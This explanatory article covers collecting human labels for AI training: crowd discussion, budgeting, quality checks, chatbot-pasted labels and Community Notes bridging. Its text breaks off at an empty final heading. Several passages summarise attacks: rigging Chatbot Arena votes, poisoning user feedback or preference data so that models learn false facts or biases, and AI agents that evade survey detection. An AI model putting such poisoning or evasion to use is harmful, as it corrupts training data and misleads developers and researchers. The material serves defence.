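When most labelers get an item wrong, one person with a good argument might persuade the rest. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) tested this with Mechanical Turk workers. The workers first had to pass a quiz on the rules, and they practiced telling good arguments from bad ones. They then answered the questions alone, and the software matched pairs who had disagreed for an online chat. Either person could end the chat without reaching agreement.

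One task had 23 hard questions about whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a place. The official rules were tricky. For example, a national official counted as living in her country, but a city official did not count as living in her city. Average accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points among workers who had chats. It rose by 6.8 points in a comparison group whose members instead read one written argument for the opposite answer and could then change their own.

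In the other task, workers looked for a word related to some clues but not to others. Their accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. This task had only 12 workers, seven questions and no comparison group, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

The researchers read the chats to see why people changed their answers. On the first task, 79% of the changes happened because an argument convinced the worker and 18% because the worker learned a rule. Workers who had chatted were not significantly more accurate on new questions afterward, so the study does not show that discussion can replace training.

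A chat took a worker 225 seconds on average, compared with 14 seconds to read a written argument and reconsider. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend discussion only for the hardest items, such as those in a difficult test set or a high-stakes decision. For these it may be worth the extra time, because on similar questions majority voting and reweighting both leveled off at about 65% accuracy, however many votes the researchers added.

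These questions had right answers that workers could defend by citing a rule. Discussion could do harm where nobody can check the facts, since the more persuasive person may be wrong. Agreement reached through discussion also isn't independent evidence, so a buyer should keep the answers each person gave beforehand.

### A plan for 10,000 items

A buyer can save money by starting with a few cheap votes and buying more only for items where people disagree. Sheng and colleagues simulated this on 12 datasets with labels that were 60% accurate. Models trained on the resulting labels averaged 73.7% accuracy when extra votes were spread evenly and 76.4% when they went to the items with the most uncertain votes. Also using the model's uncertainty to choose items raised the average to 79.5%.

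The prices and accuracies in this example are invented. A company has 10,000 chatbot answers, each citing a web page, and wants to know whether each page supports its answer. A crowdworker's vote costs 20 cents (one minute at $12 an hour), and an expert's label costs $6 (three minutes at $120 an hour). Crowdworkers are right 90% of the time on the 9,000 ordinary items but only 30% of the time on the 1,000 misleading ones, and the company doesn't know which are which. Experts are right 95% of the time on both kinds.

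| Step | Items | Cost | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy three crowd votes | 10,000 | $6,000 | Accept 6,940 unanimous items, 352 of them wrong |
| Buy two more votes where the first three were split | 3,060 | $1,224 | Accept 2,007 items with a 4–1 vote, 219 of them wrong |
| Send the remaining 3–2 votes to an expert | 1,053 | $6,318 | 53 wrong |

The plan costs $13,542 and gets 93.8% of the labels right. Five crowd votes on every item would cost $10,000 and get 90.9% right, while one expert label on every item would cost $60,000 and get 95% right.

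Most of the remaining mistakes are on items that the crowd agreed about, which the company would never recheck without an audit. It should therefore have an expert recheck a random sample of 300 accepted items. About 19 of these will be wrong, but an expert who is right 95% of the time will disagree with the crowd on about 32, because the expert also makes mistakes. A second expert should settle these disagreements. The audit needs about 332 expert labels and costs roughly $2,000. With 19 errors in 300, the true error rate among accepted items is probably between 4% and 10%.

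The company can then look for a pattern in the errors. Suppose the misleading items are all about tax, and the cited pages describe the rules for an earlier year. The company can send the roughly 600 tax items it had accepted to experts for another $3,600, which would raise overall accuracy to about 99% and bring the total cost to about $19,200. This is more accurate than one expert label on every item, because five crowdworkers rarely make the same mistake on an ordinary item in this example. Real errors will seldom all fall within one subject. If the audit finds no pattern and the error rate is too high, the company needs better instructions or more expert labels.

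Pairs of crowdworkers could also discuss the 1,053 items with 3–2 votes. At $12 an hour, a 225-second chat between two workers costs $1.50, a quarter of the price of an expert label, though training and waiting time would add to this. The company could try discussion on 100 of these items and have experts check the results.

Volunteers could replace the crowdworkers, whose 36,120 votes cost $7,224 per batch of 10,000 items. Suppose the company would have to spend $4,000 once on a website, plus $2,000 on recruiting and $3,000 on a coordinator for every batch. Volunteers would cost $9,000 for the first batch, more than the crowdworkers. Over two batches, they would cost $14,000, compared with $14,448 for crowdworkers, but only if enough volunteers stayed or the company could find replacements at the same price.

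## Protecting labels from carelessness, automation and manipulation

Combining votes works only if labelers read the items and report what they think. Careless labelers don't read properly. Others have a chatbot or other software answer for them. Manipulators may read every item closely but give false labels because they want a particular model or opinion to win.

Paid crowdworkers have the most to gain from carelessness, since a hurried label usually pays as much as a careful one. Anyone paid by the task is tempted to automate it, including experts, whose long written answers take the most time. Manipulation mainly threatens public voting sites and feedback buttons, because anyone can take part and people who want to change a result will do it for free.

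### Careless work

Having some quality check seems to matter more than which one is used. In *Is Quality Control Pointless?*, Krause, Hall and Caton divided 269 CrowdFlower workers among three language tasks, such as translating sentences into English, and five levels of checking. Two judges then rated the work from 0 to 1 without knowing which check each worker had faced.

| Check | Average rating |
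|---|---|
| None | 0.63 |
| Entry test announced but never given | 0.80 |
| Entry test | 0.79 |
| Entry test and automated feedback | 0.78 |
| Entry test and feedback from a person | 0.79 |

Of the workers who faced no check, 42% had an average rating below 0.6, compared with 5% of the other workers. Announcing a check can't teach anyone to translate, so it probably put off people who expected to fail. Krause and colleagues warn that workers would soon notice a fake test, so a buyer needs a real one. They also recommend spending money on training rather than on more elaborate checks.

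A test has to be long enough to separate accurate labelers from guessers. Suppose labelers answer ten yes-or-no gold items and need eight right to pass. About 5% of guessers will pass, and 7% of labelers who are 90% accurate will fail. With 20 gold items and a pass mark of 15, about 2% of guessers pass and 1% of the accurate labelers fail.

Labelers can also defeat gold items by sharing the answers, as *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) notes. A buyer should therefore replace gold items regularly. Preference comparisons seldom have a right answer, but the same paper suggests making gold items from pairs in which one answer is almost certainly better.

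Response times and repeated answers can also help identify careless labelers. The software behind Krause and colleagues' automated feedback used only how long a worker took and how many characters she typed. Its ratings correlated at 0.71 with the judges' ratings, not far below the 0.85 correlation between the two judges. Repeated answers are suspicious only if the right answers vary. If 90% of a chatbot's answers are acceptable, a perfectly accurate labeler will mark any given ten in a row "acceptable" 35% of the time. If half are acceptable, this will happen about 0.1% of the time.

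*PrivacyAlign* (2026) combined several of these signs. Workers on Prolific judged whether an AI agent's actions leaked private information and explained every judgment in writing. A language model flagged vague explanations. The researchers then reviewed workers with many flags and, if their work was poor, removed them and all their labels. They also removed clearly rushed work.

The choice of platform may matter more than any of this. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* compared 5,200 people from 10 survey platforms. Platforms with their own panel of members supplied better data than marketplaces that pool people from many sources. The panel platforms charged more per response but cost less per acceptable response. Prolific, which runs such a panel, funded the study, so a buyer should confirm the result with a small trial on each platform.

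### Answers pasted from a chatbot

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarize research abstracts (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They estimated from keystrokes and writing style that 33–46% of workers used a language model. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated around 30% when workers had no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use language models and making it harder to do so, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut use by about half.

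Later estimates of AI use vary widely between platforms. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. They counted anyone who repeatedly pasted in outside text or admitted using AI as a likely AI user. This applied to 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk, although the researchers could not confirm individual cases. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk group also had closely related internet addresses, so some accounts may have belonged to the same people.

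Stricter selection seemed to help even on Mechanical Turk. *SimulatorArena* (2025) accepted only workers with the "Masters" qualification, at least 1,000 completed tasks and a 98% approval rate, and paid them about $20 an hour. It marked only about 6% of them as low quality. But GPT-4o did the first round of checking, and well-written AI answers could have passed it.

Some paid AI trainers also paste in AI answers. Cox (2026) reported in September that several OpenAI contractors had lost their jobs for doing this, in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. The agencies involved manage more than 10,000 contractors and audit them for AI use, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026).

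*The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* (Landymore) describes internal documents, obtained by Inc. magazine, about an earlier Scale AI project for Google that was supposed to employ experts. According to the documents, contributors sent in gibberish, false information and reasoning copied from ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. A former manager said that nobody verified degrees, and some people came back after Scale had caught them. Scale called the story inaccurate and said it removed spam before customers received anything. A buyer of expert labels should ask the supplier how it checks qualifications.

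A label pasted from a chatbot may be correct, and even better than the worker's own. But the buyer has paid a person's wage for something a model could supply for a few cents, and no longer has an independent check on the model. If a chatbot wrote both the label and the answer being judged, both may contain the same mistake.

### Accounts with no person behind them

An AI agent can now complete a whole survey by itself. The political scientist Sean Westwood built one that evaded detection 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. It is less clear how many such agents are taking surveys.

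*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* found automated responses in 11–16% of its Mechanical Turk data and at most 1% elsewhere. Most appeared to come from simple, old-fashioned bots. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that the share of participants who failed its AI tests ranged from 6% to 41% across seven platforms, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. If agents always fail these tests and humans online fail them as often as humans in person, agents supplied about 4% of responses on the best platform and 40% on the worst.

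The lower estimate depends on a detection tool that Prolific built. In a trial, the tool correctly classified all 125 AI-completed surveys and all 124 human ones, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. Westwood objects that outsiders can't test the tool and that Prolific has a financial stake in the result. Both objections are fair, and a buyer would need to run its own checks to settle the matter.

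Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that completing one survey is much easier than maintaining a believable account on a platform that tracks devices and past behavior. One of them works for Prolific and another has advised it, but the distinction is useful, since a buyer who recruits through an open link loses the protection of that tracking.

### Why attention checks catch less

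An attention check is a simple question or instruction, such as "choose 'disagree' here", that tests whether a person is reading. AI agents pass nearly all conventional attention checks, according to the review *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*. Careful, coherent answers are no longer good evidence that a careful person wrote them.

Speed has also become a weaker warning sign. The likely AI users in Xu and Malkin's surveys typically took about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though the difference was not statistically significant. Comprehension questions still caught some of them. On one such question, 67% answered correctly, compared with 91% of the others, even though leading chatbots got it right. Xu and Malkin suspect that these people used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest without reading.

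Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use but did not produce good data. At least 27.5% of people may still have used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation. Evidently, many people who would have pasted an answer were unwilling to write their own.

In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine AI agents each complete a survey 40 times. Every agent failed at least one check, but no check reliably caught all nine. For example, a log of pasted text caught two commercial agents every time but never the other seven. Written answers were the best way to tell agents from people. Running an agent cost between almost nothing and $1.81 per survey, while human participants earned £0.75, so some agents could be run at a profit.

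A buyer should therefore use several kinds of check and ask for a short written reason with at least some labels. Platforms can also verify their members' identities. Prolific released a check for AI-written answers in May 2025. Its chief executive, Bradley, says the company also verifies identity documents and, since February 2026, has offered checks for non-human behavior throughout a study. If an AI agent gets through, Prolific pays the buyer twice the cost of that response.

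Most oversight labels are clicks, so software that detects AI writing can't tell whether an AI chose them. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring labelers by what they add to an AI's labels. The buyer has an AI model label the items, then compares labelers' answers within a group of items that the model labeled the same way. Within that group, a labeler who thinks for herself should agree with other labelers more often when they label the same item than when they label different ones.

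Suppose an AI model calls 100 answers acceptable, but 20 of them contain an error. Ana and Ben each independently notice 15 of the 20 errors and never flag a good answer. On average, they agree on 92.5% of the items. Ana's label on one item matches Ben's label on another, randomly chosen item 74.5% of the time, so Ana's score is the difference, 0.18. Chloe copies the AI and always answers "acceptable". She matches Ben 85% of the time whether their labels are for the same item or different ones, so she scores zero.

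In tests with simulated cheats, this method was more reliable than the alternatives when a crowd included both honest labelers and cheats. It works only if the buyer's AI model gives answers similar to those of the models that labelers copy. It may also miss labelers who form their own opinion and then mix it with the AI's.

Every check wrongly flags some honest labelers. With an error rate of 2.4%, a check would flag 24 of every 1,000 honest labelers. A buyer should treat one failed check as a reason to look more closely, and dismiss someone only when several signs agree.

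### People who want a particular result

The maker of a weak AI model gains publicity if the model rises in a public ranking. A company may want chatbots to praise its product, and a political group may want them to repeat its version of events. Any of them can submit false labels on a public site, and doing so takes only time.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated an attack on Chatbot Arena's ranking. The attack needed 126 false votes to lift a model from 129th place to 128th, and 1,246 to lift it 50 places. These figures count only comparisons in which the model appeared. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that any one model appeared in only about 1% of comparisons. An attacker would therefore have to go through more than 10,000 comparisons to gain a single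 place.

Min and colleagues then found a more efficient attack that improved a model's rank with only hundreds of votes. They tested it on a copy of 1.7 million past votes, not on the live site. They had warned Arena about the threat in September 2024. Arena already looked for bots and unusual voting patterns, and discarded votes when an answer revealed the model's name. Daily limits on votes per internet address would largely stop the slower attack, since one address limited to 50 votes a day would need 200 days to cast 10,000. Such limits are much less effective against an attack that needs only hundreds of votes, and Min and colleagues concluded that the site needed stronger defenses.

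False feedback can do more damage in a chatbot, because the developer may train the model on it. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single ordinary user could change a model's behavior for everyone with only prompts and upvotes or downvotes. The changes included invented facts, false financial news and less secure code. A developer can limit how much any one user's votes count, and can check the facts in answers that users liked before training on them.

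Manipulators can also plant false preference comparisons in a training dataset. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) tested planted comparisons that favored answers mentioning a chosen subject positively or negatively. The reward model learned this preference and passed it on to the language model. The attack succeeded only if the reward model preferred the planted answers to good ordinary ones at least 82.8% of the time. A developer can look for such a preference before training the language model, for example by scoring pairs of answers that differ only in which company they praise.

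People with a cause can still try to influence labels when labelers are paid. An AI safety advocate has openly proposed running targeted advertisements on forums that paid labelers visit, to persuade them to give safety more weight. The author prefers this to having advocates take labeling jobs, because there are too few advocates. The proposal is well meant, and its author admits that labelers might see it as ideological interference. But a company or government could use the same method for its own ends, and the author concedes that any effect on labels would be difficult or impossible to verify.

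Ordinary gold items won't expose a labeler who lies about only one subject. A buyer can compare each labeler's accuracy across subjects and look for accounts that agree with each other unusually often on a single subject. The buyer can also have trusted people relabel a random sample of items from any subject that outsiders might want to influence.

### What random assignment prevents

Suppose five people label each yes-or-no item, and software picks them at random from a large pool. An attacker who controls 10% of the accounts decides the result when at least three of the five are hers. The probability of this is

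10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086,

or about 0.9%. Honest labelers' mistakes make her influence larger, because she then needs fewer votes of her own. The last column below assumes that honest labelers are right 90% of the time, that their mistakes are independent and that the attacker always votes for the wrong answer.

| Attacker's share of the pool | Items where she has a majority | Items with a wrong result |
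|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 13.8% |

Random assignment no longer protects the labels if labelers choose their own items. Suppose 1,000 people each label 50 of 10,000 items, so that each item gets five labels, and an attacker cares about only 50 items that mention her company. With random assignment and 100 accounts, she can expect a majority on fewer than one of the 50. If labelers can choose, she needs only three accounts, provided each labels all 50 items before the other places fill up.

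Random assignment protects the result for each item, but it doesn't reduce an attacker's share of all labels. If a developer buys one label per comparison and trains a reward model on those labels, an attacker with 10% of the accounts still supplies about 10% of the training data. The developer needs several labels per comparison, or at least enough overlap to see which labelers disagree with the rest. Random assignment also does little if one person can easily open hundreds of accounts, so the developer needs to check labelers' identities.

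### Approval from people who usually disagree

Community Notes, which began publicly in 2021 as Birdwatch, lets users of the social network X write notes to appear under misleading posts and rate whether other users' notes are helpful. X chooses which notes appear by bridging, a rule that favors notes with support from people who usually disagree with each other. Under a simple majority vote, the largest or best organized camp would decide which notes appeared.

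*Two Fault Lines* (2026) gives the formula for predicting how a user will rate a note:

predicted rating = μ + i(user) + i(note) + f(user) × f(note)

Ratings are 0, 0.5 or 1. Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, i(user) is how generous the user is, f(user) is the user's viewpoint, f(note) is the note's slant, and i(note) is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that the software estimates all these numbers, including viewpoints, from the ratings alone. X generally publishes a note if its helpfulness is above 0.4 and its slant is between −0.5 and 0.5.

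Suppose the baseline is 0.2, all users are equally generous, and their viewpoints are either +1 or −1.

- Ninety users from the first camp approve a note and ten from the second reject it. The formula has to predict 1 for the first camp and 0 for the second, which gives a helpfulness of 0.3 and a slant of 0.5. X does not publish the note, although 90% of users approved it.
- Another note has the approval of 80% of users in each camp. Its helpfulness is 0.6 and its slant is 0, so X publishes it.

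Another 900 approvals from the first camp would not help the first note. The real system also lowers the helpfulness scores of notes with few ratings, which makes a note less likely to be published because of chance or a small organized group.

This caution probably delays or blocks some accurate notes. By November 2026 Community Notes had about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, according to *Needs More Ratings* (2026). The paper examined 529,847 unpublished notes that had missed only the helpfulness threshold, and 33.7% of them had good enough ratings but too few.

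Organized groups can still cheat. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) shows that coordinated accounts can appear to disagree and then support the same note, so that the core formula counts them as a diverse group. This takes more effort than casting many votes for one side, and X has added protections against organized rating that the analysis did not cover. X also removes raters who often disagree with the final decisions. This filter may catch saboteurs, but it could also remove honest people with unusual views. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) bases the conclusion in its title on simulations.

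X measures viewpoint on a single scale because a more detailed model might fit noise. People at opposite ends of that scale can still share a mistake, for instance about a drug's side effects, so bridging can't replace a pharmacist. A developer could use bridging for chatbot answers on divisive political questions if each labeler rates many of the same items as others. With only two or three ratings per person, the software could not estimate anyone's viewpoint.

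### Threats and defenses by group

| Group | Main threats | Warning signs | Defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid crowdworkers | Careless work, pasted AI answers, automated accounts | Failed gold items, rushed or identical answers, pasted text, related internet addresses | Entry test, hidden gold items, written reasons, a platform that verifies identity |
| Experts | Pasted AI reasoning, false credentials, a stake in the result | Vague reasons, poor results on items from their own field | Proof of qualifications, declared interests, a second expert on a random sample |
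| Volunteers with accounts | Organized groups, casual clicking | New accounts that agree unusually often on one subject | Random assignment, several labels per item, a limit on labels per person |
| Public voters and chatbot users | Rigged votes, poisoned feedback | Bursts of votes, results that differ from a trusted panel's | Vote limits, bot detection, less weight per user, fact checks before training |

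## How labelers' views change a model and its test scores

Honest, careful labelers can disagree about whether an answer is rude or comforting, so a model's behavior and test scores may depend on whom the developer asked. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from several social groups, trained separate models on each group's ratings and compared how the models behaved.

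### How groups rated the same answers

Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five AI answers on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. Every prompt was about gender. One was a question about why Australian women were so aggressive and stupid. The answers came from a small model with no safety filtering, which the researchers sometimes told to write as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. About three people rated each answer, and their scores differed about 85% of the time.

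The table lists the statistically significant differences between groups. The odds of agreeing are the chance that a person agrees divided by the chance that she doesn't. An odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. The last column shows what each ratio would mean for an answer on which 40% of the comparison group agreed.

| Group and comparison group | Statement | Odds ratio | Share agreeing, if 40% of the comparison group do |
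|---|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | The answer is toxic | 0.82 | 35% |
| Men, compared with women | The answer is stereotypically biased | 0.79 | 35% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | The answer is sensitive | 1.28 | 46% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | The answer is emotionally aware | 1.27 | 46% |
| Black participants, compared with White | The answer is sensitive | 1.58 | 51% |
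| Black participants, compared with White | The answer is emotionally aware | 1.44 | 49% |
| Ages 51–60, compared with 18–30 | The answer is helpful | 0.59 | 28% |

The paper's summary describes the first of these results as men rating the answers "18% less toxic", which is easy to misread because the gap between men and women in the example is about 5 percentage points.

Many other comparisons showed no significant difference. Liberals and conservatives gave similar toxicity ratings, as did Black and White participants. Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

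*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) found almost the reverse with ordinary Reddit comments. Women and men did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the comments, but Black participants' ratings were about 0.29 points higher than White participants' on a five-point scale. The material probably explains much of the contrast, since prompts about women are likely to divide women and men. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) notes that differences seem strongest when the content concerns the labelers' own group, as when LGBTQ people rate homophobic comments. For that example it cites *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), which compared African American and LGBTQ raters with a control group. A developer therefore can't assume that a gap found in one study will appear in its own data, or that groups who agreed in one study will agree on other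 material.

### Training a model on each group's ratings

Ali and colleagues then trained pairs of models that differed only in whose ratings they learned from, using the same number of ratings from each group. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model without a separate reward model by making highly rated answers more likely relative to poorly rated ones. They repeated every comparison with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters.

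Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each new answer's toxicity from 0 to 1 and classified the answer as emotionally aware or not.

| Ratings used for training | Result, averaged over seven models |
|---|---|
| Women's instead of men's | Toxicity 3.5 points lower |
| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness 4.9 points higher |
| White participants' instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness 4.6 points higher |

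These are points on a 100-point scale, and all three differences were statistically significant. The effects were also narrow. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings did not significantly change emotional awareness.

The direction of each effect fits how the group rated answers. Men called fewer answers toxic, so training on their ratings penalized rudeness less. Conservatives and Black participants were more likely to call an answer emotionally aware, so their ratings probably did less to push a model toward greater emotional awareness.

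The model trained on Black participants' ratings may have scored lower because of how the answers were graded, not because it was worse. GPT-4o-mini classified which answers were emotionally aware, and if its classifications fit White liberals' idea of emotional awareness better than other people's, models trained on White liberals' ratings will score higher for that reason alone. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time, but their idea of emotional awareness may also have been closer to White liberals'. A better test would have Black and White participants rate both models' answers without knowing which model wrote them.

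People within each group also disagreed. Ali and colleagues measured their agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does and also works for rating scales. Alpha was 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among White participants, 0.38 among both women and men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.44 among Black participants. A model trained on women's ratings therefore learned an average of ratings that often differed, and a different sample of women might have produced a somewhat different model.

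The samples were also small. Only 138 participants were Black, so they supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. The seven models were small too, and all had had their safety training weakened or removed. It is uncertain whether effects of 3 to 5 points would appear in a large commercial model, or with prompts unrelated to gender.

### Why majority votes did badly

In another experiment, Ali and colleagues used everyone's toxicity ratings but combined them in five ways. The table shows how much each method lowered a model's toxicity score, compared with the same model before training.

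| How the researchers combined the ratings | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings of each answer | 0.229 |
| Took the most common rating | 0.158 |
| Used one person's rating | 0.146 |
| Kept only answers on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than keeping only the most common one. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among labelers contains useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority views.

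The amount of data could explain part of the advantage, but probably not most of it. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings and only 1,761 answers, yet averaging, which also leaves one label per answer, did almost as well as keeping every rating. That result also weakens the researchers' own explanation, because an average hides disagreement too. Ratings of 1, 2 and 3 have the same average as three ratings of 2. The experiment is better evidence for using everyone's ratings than for keeping the disagreement visible.

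Majority voting was also at a disadvantage here, because three people rating an answer on a five-point scale often give three different ratings. The researchers broke such ties at random, which amounts to using one person's rating, so majority voting had nearly the same effect as that method. A majority vote would probably have lost less information with nine raters and a yes-or-no question. The last method, which used only answers with unanimous ratings, did worst, but there were only about 260 such answers, so the models trained on them had very little to learn from.

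Majority voting can still exaggerate a preference when there are many raters. Suppose that 70% of labelers prefer an answer with a joke to the same answer without one. If a developer trains a reward model on every vote, the formula for preference comparisons gives the joke 0.85 extra points, because 1 / (1 + e^−0.85) is 0.70. If the developer instead trains on the majority of three votes for each pair, the answer with the joke is preferred in 78% of pairs and the joke adds 1.29 points. With nine votes, those figures rise to 90% and 2.21 points.

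Majority voting suits questions of fact, where the minority is usually wrong, but on questions of taste it makes a divided group look nearly unanimous. Keeping every vote only partly protects the 30% who dislike the joke, because the joke still earns points and training may teach the model to joke whenever it can. But the bonus is then 0.85 instead of 2.21, so other parts of the reward can outweigh it more easily.

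### How little demographics reveal about one person

Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether a labeler's demographics help predict her labels. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 people in the United States had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict each person's rating of each text. One version received only the text. Others also received the labeler's age, gender, race and education, or an identification number that let the model learn her habits from her other ratings.

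Demographics improved the predictions a little, but the identification number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the number did not improve them substantially further. When the researchers tested the model on people whose ratings it had not been trained on, demographics hardly helped.

The small gain from demographics came mostly from people with a unique profile, such as the only Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree. For them, the profile worked like an identification number. Demographics helped little or not at all for people who shared a profile with many others, so the model had apparently learned almost nothing about how groups differ.

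This result is compatible with the differences that Ali and colleagues found. If 40% of women and 35% of men call an answer toxic, the best guess for any one person, woman or man, is "not toxic", so knowing the person's gender would not make the guess more accurate. But if a developer collects thousands of ratings from women instead of men, the training data will include the 5-point difference, which can affect the model.

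The evidence is mixed. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics helped more than identification numbers did, and a 2024 study of sexism labels by Jiang and colleagues in which attitudes related to the task mattered more than demographics. A developer who wants to know what its labelers think should therefore look at their labels and ask about relevant attitudes instead of relying on their age and gender.

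### Other choices that change the model

The choice of method can matter as much as who does the labeling. Ali and colleagues measured the effects of several such choices with the same seven models and toxicity score.

| Choice | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
| Five-point ratings instead of agree-or-disagree ratings | 0.044 |
| Every rating instead of the most common one | 0.084 |
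| DPO instead of another training method, GRPO | 0.139 |

The comparison is rough because the models in the first row learned from only part of the data, and those in the last row learned from ratings of both toxicity and emotional awareness. The researchers also made the agree-or-disagree ratings by converting five-point ones and dropping the neutral answers, so the second difference may come partly from having less data. Still, a developer that recruits its labelers carefully and then reduces their ratings to a majority vote could lose more from the vote than it gained from the recruiting.

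Instructions can affect labels more than any of the gaps between groups do. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement between labelers. Such guidelines leave labelers little room for their own views, so the model mostly reflects the views of the people who wrote the rules. If a company bans insults and defines them precisely, women and men should label most answers the same way, and rewriting the definition could change the labels far more than replacing the labelers would. Even small changes in wording can matter, as they did in the experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues.

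The model a developer starts from also has its own tendencies. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference comparisons. When they scored answers to a question asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom".

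To find out whether more labels would remove this difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons. They compared how the models scored words about relationships, such as "family", and words about individual achievement, such as "success". It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to largely close the gap between models built on Gemma and those built on Llama, and the source of the comparisons mattered little. Models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons.

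A developer with 5,000 comparisons from a carefully chosen panel should therefore not expect the panel's values to replace those of the original model. But one-word answers are a limited test. A reward model that scores "Freedom" above "Love" may still score replies to an angry customer much as a model with the opposite ranking does.

Labelers may have more influence over style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that models trained to imitate human preferences favored structured answers 89.5% of the time and wordy ones 60.1% of the time. The paper examined the training data of widely used reward models for the cause, and notes that earlier work had linked length to people's choices. Labelers' preference for lists or long answers appears in many comparisons, whatever the topic, so a reward model has many examples to learn it from.

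### What is known about volunteers' values

Surveys of volunteers mostly describe who they are. OpenAssistant's survey respondents, for example, were mostly young men. Knowing this doesn't show whether volunteers tolerate insults more than paid workers do, or care more about privacy.

The gender imbalance alone might not matter much. If 40% of women would call an answer toxic, the odds ratio from Ali and colleagues implies that 35.4% of men would. A group with equal numbers of women and men would then call it toxic 37.7% of the time, and a group that is 89.1% male, like OpenAssistant's respondents, would do so 35.9% of the time, a difference of less than 2 percentage points. The beliefs that lead someone to volunteer to help build an open chatbot could have a larger effect, and they are hard to infer from gender and age.

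People who are committed to a cause can label differently from a general crowd. Waseem (2016), in *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, studied how labelers' knowledge of hate speech affects the classifiers trained on their labels. The feminist and anti-racist activists in that study systematically disagreed with crowdworkers, according to *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021). The activists differed from the crowdworkers in both knowledge and political commitment, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. It is also weak evidence about volunteers who label galaxies or chat with a bot for fun.

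At least one study has trained the same model on volunteer labels and on paid labels, but it was not designed to compare the two groups. *HelpSteer2* (2024) used Llama 3 70B to build one reward model from OpenAssistant's volunteer data and another from Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, which paid workers made. It tested both on Reward Bench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers.

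| Training data | Overall | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, from volunteers | 79.1 | 76.0 | 89.9 |
| Anthropic, from paid workers | 73.9 | 81.2 | 65.6 |

The two projects used different prompts, answers and instructions, so these scores do not show that volunteers are better at judging reasoning or worse at judging safety. Anthropic had collected separate comparisons for harmlessness, which probably raised the safety score for its data. Reward Bench also has an answer key, so it measures accuracy, not whose values the reward model learned.

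A researcher could isolate the effect of using volunteers by having volunteers and paid workers compare the same answers under the same instructions, then training one copy of a model on each group's comparisons. Both groups, and ideally a representative panel, would have to judge the resulting models. Neither Ali and colleagues nor *HelpSteer2* did this.

### The same models with different judges

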